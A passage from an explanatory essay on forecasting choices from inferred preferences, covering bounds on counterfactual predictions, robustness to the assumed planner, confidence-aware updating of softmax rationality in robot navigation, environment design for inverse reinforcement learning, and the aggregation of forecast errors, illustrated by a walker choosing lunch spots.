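The lunches at the walker's old office showed only that d − 3c = 0.5, where d is her preference for the café and c is her dislike of each block. If c could be anything from 0 to 1, the forecast chance that she visits the café in the new district could be anything from 62% to 8%. If other evidence puts c between 0.2 and 0.5, the range narrows to 27–48%. A café owner who needs her to come on at least a quarter of days can then go ahead without knowing her exact tastes, because even the lowest forecast is above 25%.

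The range should include explanations that fit almost as well as the best one, since a finite log can't rule them out. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example with a good and a bad state, the exact opposite of the true reward fitted both observed environments nearly perfectly. A modeller might keep every explanation under which the log is at least a twentieth as probable as it is under the best one.

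Economists can calculate such ranges for whole populations without estimating anybody's reward. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (2019) derives limits on choices from a set of options that nobody has faced, assuming only that each person has stable preferences. Suppose 70% of people choose the café over doughnuts, and 60% choose the café over noodles. When all three are on offer, the café's share must be between 30% and 60%. It can't exceed 60% because the other 40% prefer noodles to the café. It can't fall below 30% because the 30% who prefer doughnuts to the café and the 40% who prefer noodles to it make up at most 70% of people.

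If the café closes, however, the share choosing doughnuts over noodles could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) notes that a set of predictions can be too large to be of much practical use. A modeller can narrow it by adding assumptions, but should then say which assumption narrowed it. A wide range also shows that the modeller should collect different data next. Bellot and colleagues' bounds can show the same need when the uncertainty is about the agent's beliefs.

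### Changing the planner as well

Forecasts computed from a range of rewards can span a misleadingly narrow range if they all assume the same planner. The agent described earlier eats at her favourite place nine days in ten and otherwise tosses a coin between the other two. When the café closes, a modeller who assumes softmax choice forecasts doughnuts on 50% of days, although the true figure is 90%. With 1,000 lunches in the log, he would estimate his margin of error at about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000, at about 3.

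If he adds her actual rule to his list of planners, he gets two more forecasts. She will choose doughnuts on 90% of days if they are her second choice, and on 10% if the vending machine is her second choice. All three forecasts fit the log equally well, so his forecast should be a range from 10% to 90%.

Candidate models of a person on foot might include a planner that takes the shortest path, one that prefers streets pointing towards the goal, one that gives in to temptation, and one that relies on predictions learned before a street closed. It is better to report their forecasts separately than to average them, weighted by how well each model fits the data, because the better-fitting model can be the one that fails when it matters, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 dull days.

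A more systematic approach starts from one model and gradually relaxes an assumption. Softmax choice follows from assuming a particular distribution for the unmeasured influences on each choice. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) lets the distribution differ from the assumed one by up to a chosen amount, then calculates the lowest and highest forecasts consistent with the data. As that amount grows, these bounds approach the ones that would hold with no assumption about the distribution's shape. If a small departure is enough to reverse the forecast, the forecast depended on a distribution assumed for convenience.

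This method keeps the rest of the model, so it wouldn't reveal that the agent has a goal the model omits. Agreement between several planners can mislead for the same reason. If none of them accounts for hills, they may all predict that the walker will take the same steep street.

### Watching the first moves

Once the agent starts to act, the modeller can compare its moves with the forecast. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this by updating β, the consistency parameter in softmax choice, after every step. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person, rather than of how rational she is. After she takes action u in state x, the new probability of each value is

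b′(β) ∝ P(u|x, β) b(β),

where b(β) is its old probability.

Suppose a robot expects a pedestrian to walk to a doorway, and she can step forward, left, right or back. A sideways step leaves her about 1 metre further from the door than a forward step, and a backward step about 2 metres further. Let β be either 10 or 0.05. She almost always steps forward when β is 10, but only 26% of the time when it is 0.05.

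| What the robot has observed | Probability that β is 10 | Forecast of a forward step next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 63% |
| One forward step | 0.79 | 85% |
| Three forward steps | 0.98 | 99% |
| Three forward steps, then one sideways | 0.01 | 27% |

The sideways step is about 5,500 times as probable at the lower β, so it outweighs all three forward steps. If β = 1 were included as a third possibility with the same starting probability, the final forecast would be about 50%. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and let their probabilities drift back towards equality over time, so that one odd step doesn't count against the model for long.

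The test replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people, in three set-ups, to a simulated quadcopter flying through the same space. When the model included the person's goal and there were no obstacles, updating β worked about as well as fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked round a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the quadcopter kept further away from them and arrived sooner with an updated β than with a fixed one. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the quadcopter came about as close to them either way, but arrived several seconds earlier with the updated β.

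The comparison tested only two fixed values, both extreme, so a moderate one might have done nearly as well. The recorded people also couldn't react to the quadcopter. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a real robot moved among up to five people while updating its estimates of β and each person's likely goal together. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers excluded fast movement from the forecasts for anyone the camera showed standing still.

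Lu and colleagues also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the behavior of the people, who often changed course in response to the robot.

A low β is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem. The pedestrian may be avoiding a spill, looking for her keys or heading for another door, and each would lead to a different next move. The sign also comes too late for some decisions. A café owner can use the walker's first lunches in the new district to decide how much food to order, but he signed the lease a month before those lunches.

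### Choosing where to watch next

Before committing himself, the owner might be able to observe the walker somewhere else. Suppose he needs to know whether she is a café-lover or the tireless walker, who doesn't mind distance and slightly prefers the café. The last column of the table shows how many lunches he would need to observe, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she is a café-lover, if she is one.

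| Blocks to café and to doughnut shop | Café-lover picks café | Tireless walker picks café | Lunches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | No number is enough |
| 3 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 18 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 12 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 3 to 4 |

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of choice. For each available environment T, their method finds the policy that does best on average over the rewards that remain plausible, and calculates how much it loses compared with knowing the true reward. It then picks the environment where that loss is greatest:

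max over T of min over π of E[V\*(R,T) − V(π,R,T)].

Here V is the total reward that policy π earns under reward R, V\* is the most any policy could earn, and E averages over the plausible rewards. The office three blocks from both shops would score zero, because the best choice there is the café under either reward. At the office eight blocks from the café, the best choice depends on the reward. If the two rewards are equally likely, going for doughnuts loses less on average, at 0.25. The method therefore ignores uncertainty that wouldn't change the best action in any available environment.

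In one test, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze with patches of lava. Watching it repeatedly in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. After watching two walks in each of three mazes chosen by the method, the learner had found all three goals.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then tried larger tasks, in which a simulated body (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Swimmer) has to move forwards. They gave each method 50 demonstrations by the expert and tested it in ten environments where none of the demonstrations took place. The environments differed in gravity and body shape. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random actions.

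| Task | Reward learned in chosen environments | In random environments | In one environment | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments deliberately helped in the maze and for Swimmer, but random selection did about as well for the other two bodies. Behaviour cloning beat the other methods by a wide margin on Swimmer, because the copied movements kept working when gravity and body shape changed. A modeller can discover an exception like this before settling on a method by testing in held-out environments. However, the scores measure how much reward a policy earned, not how often it predicted the expert's exact moves.

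Villin and colleagues add a guarantee. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, which it needs to identify the informative ones. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the agent's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain after earlier demonstrations.

After the first phase, they prove that the greatest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments to the list can lengthen the first phase but doesn't slow this decline. In an environment outside the list, part of the error may never go away. If none of the walker's possible offices is near a hill, an observer can't learn how much she dislikes climbing, however many lunches they observe.

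The reported fivefold saving comes from a version without the first phase, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. On a set of 100 random mazes, that version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. The version with the guarantee caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. How long the first phase needs to be depends on the unknown reward, so the experiments used a third of the demonstrations for it, which was probably too many.

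They also learned rewards from 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments varied irregularly, the worst loss was 13.6 for the guaranteed version, 16.5 for the earlier method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 19.6 for simple cycling. A reward learned in only one environment had a loss of 24.4, higher than the 20.0 for behaviour cloning.

The method often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal, a kind that Kleine Buening and colleagues considered useless. These mazes are informative in the newer study because its expert follows a form of softmax choice. When it can't reach a goal, it wanders evenly, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally. A real person in a maze with no exit might instead stop moving or call for help. The value of the extra information therefore depends on how well the assumed choice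 rule describes the expert, and the simulated experts followed that rule exactly.

Few forecasters can change a city's layout, but they can choose which existing records to buy or which days to study. Villin and colleagues also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance, which would suit a survey that must be planned before data collection starts.

### Why longer plans are harder to forecast

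A small error in the estimated reward can matter a lot on a long trip. Suppose a modeller estimates that each block subtracts 0.5 from the walker's reward, but the true figure is 0.6. If he predicts a 50% chance that she will choose a better shop three blocks further away over a nearby one, the true chance is 43%. If the better shop is 12 blocks further away, and good enough that he still predicts 50%, the true chance is only 23%, because the same error per block adds up over four times as many blocks.

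Errors in the discount factor build up too. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value with a factor of 0.99 and 36% with a factor of 0.98. A modeller who has watched only short trips, where the difference is slight, could confuse two walkers with these factors.

Small risks also add up when a forecast has to hold for a whole trip. If a robot has a 1% chance of hitting someone at each of 20 moments, the overall chance is 18% if the risks are independent, but could be as low as 1% if they all come from the same possible mistake. Fisac and colleagues use the highest single risk as their estimate for the whole path. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, but their robot keeps replanning as it observes the person. Such systems' success over a few seconds is therefore weak evidence about plans that will run for an hour without correction.

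How much the errors matter depends on what the modeller needs to predict. A forecast of the walker's destination may hold even if the forecast of her route doesn't, unless a wrong turn takes her past a tempting doughnut shop. The modeller should therefore score forecasts of hidden trips on the outcome he cares about and over the length he needs to predict.

### Getting the crowd right and the person wrong

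A forecast can also be much more accurate for a group than for any of its members. Suppose 1,000 café-lovers each choose the café with probability 0.27 and decide independently. The best guess for each person is doughnuts, which will be wrong 27% of the time. But the café's share of the group will almost certainly be between 24% and 30%, because the random differences between individual choices mostly cancel out. In the data that Andrews and colleagues used, people gave different values to the same lottery, so a model that knew only the lottery could never predict everyone's value exactly.

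Errors that affect everyone in the same way don't cancel out. Train's model overestimated the appeal of walking to the station, and a larger sample would have made that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Errors that cancel in one place may not cancel in another. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of students and 10% of office workers will choose a café, when the true figures are 10% and 30%. In a district with equal numbers of each, its overall forecast of 20% is right. In a district where 80% are students, it predicts that 26% will choose a café, but only 14% do.

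A model can also match the observed shares while assuming the wrong mix of preferences. If a crowd splits evenly between the café and the doughnut shop, everyone may be indifferent, or half may prefer the café by 3 and half the doughnut shop by 3. If the café then offers each person a voucher worth 1, its share rises to 73% in the indifferent crowd but only to 55% in the divided one. The modeller can find out which crowd it is by following the same people for a few days before the offer, because indifferent people will keep switching and the others will mostly go back to the same place.
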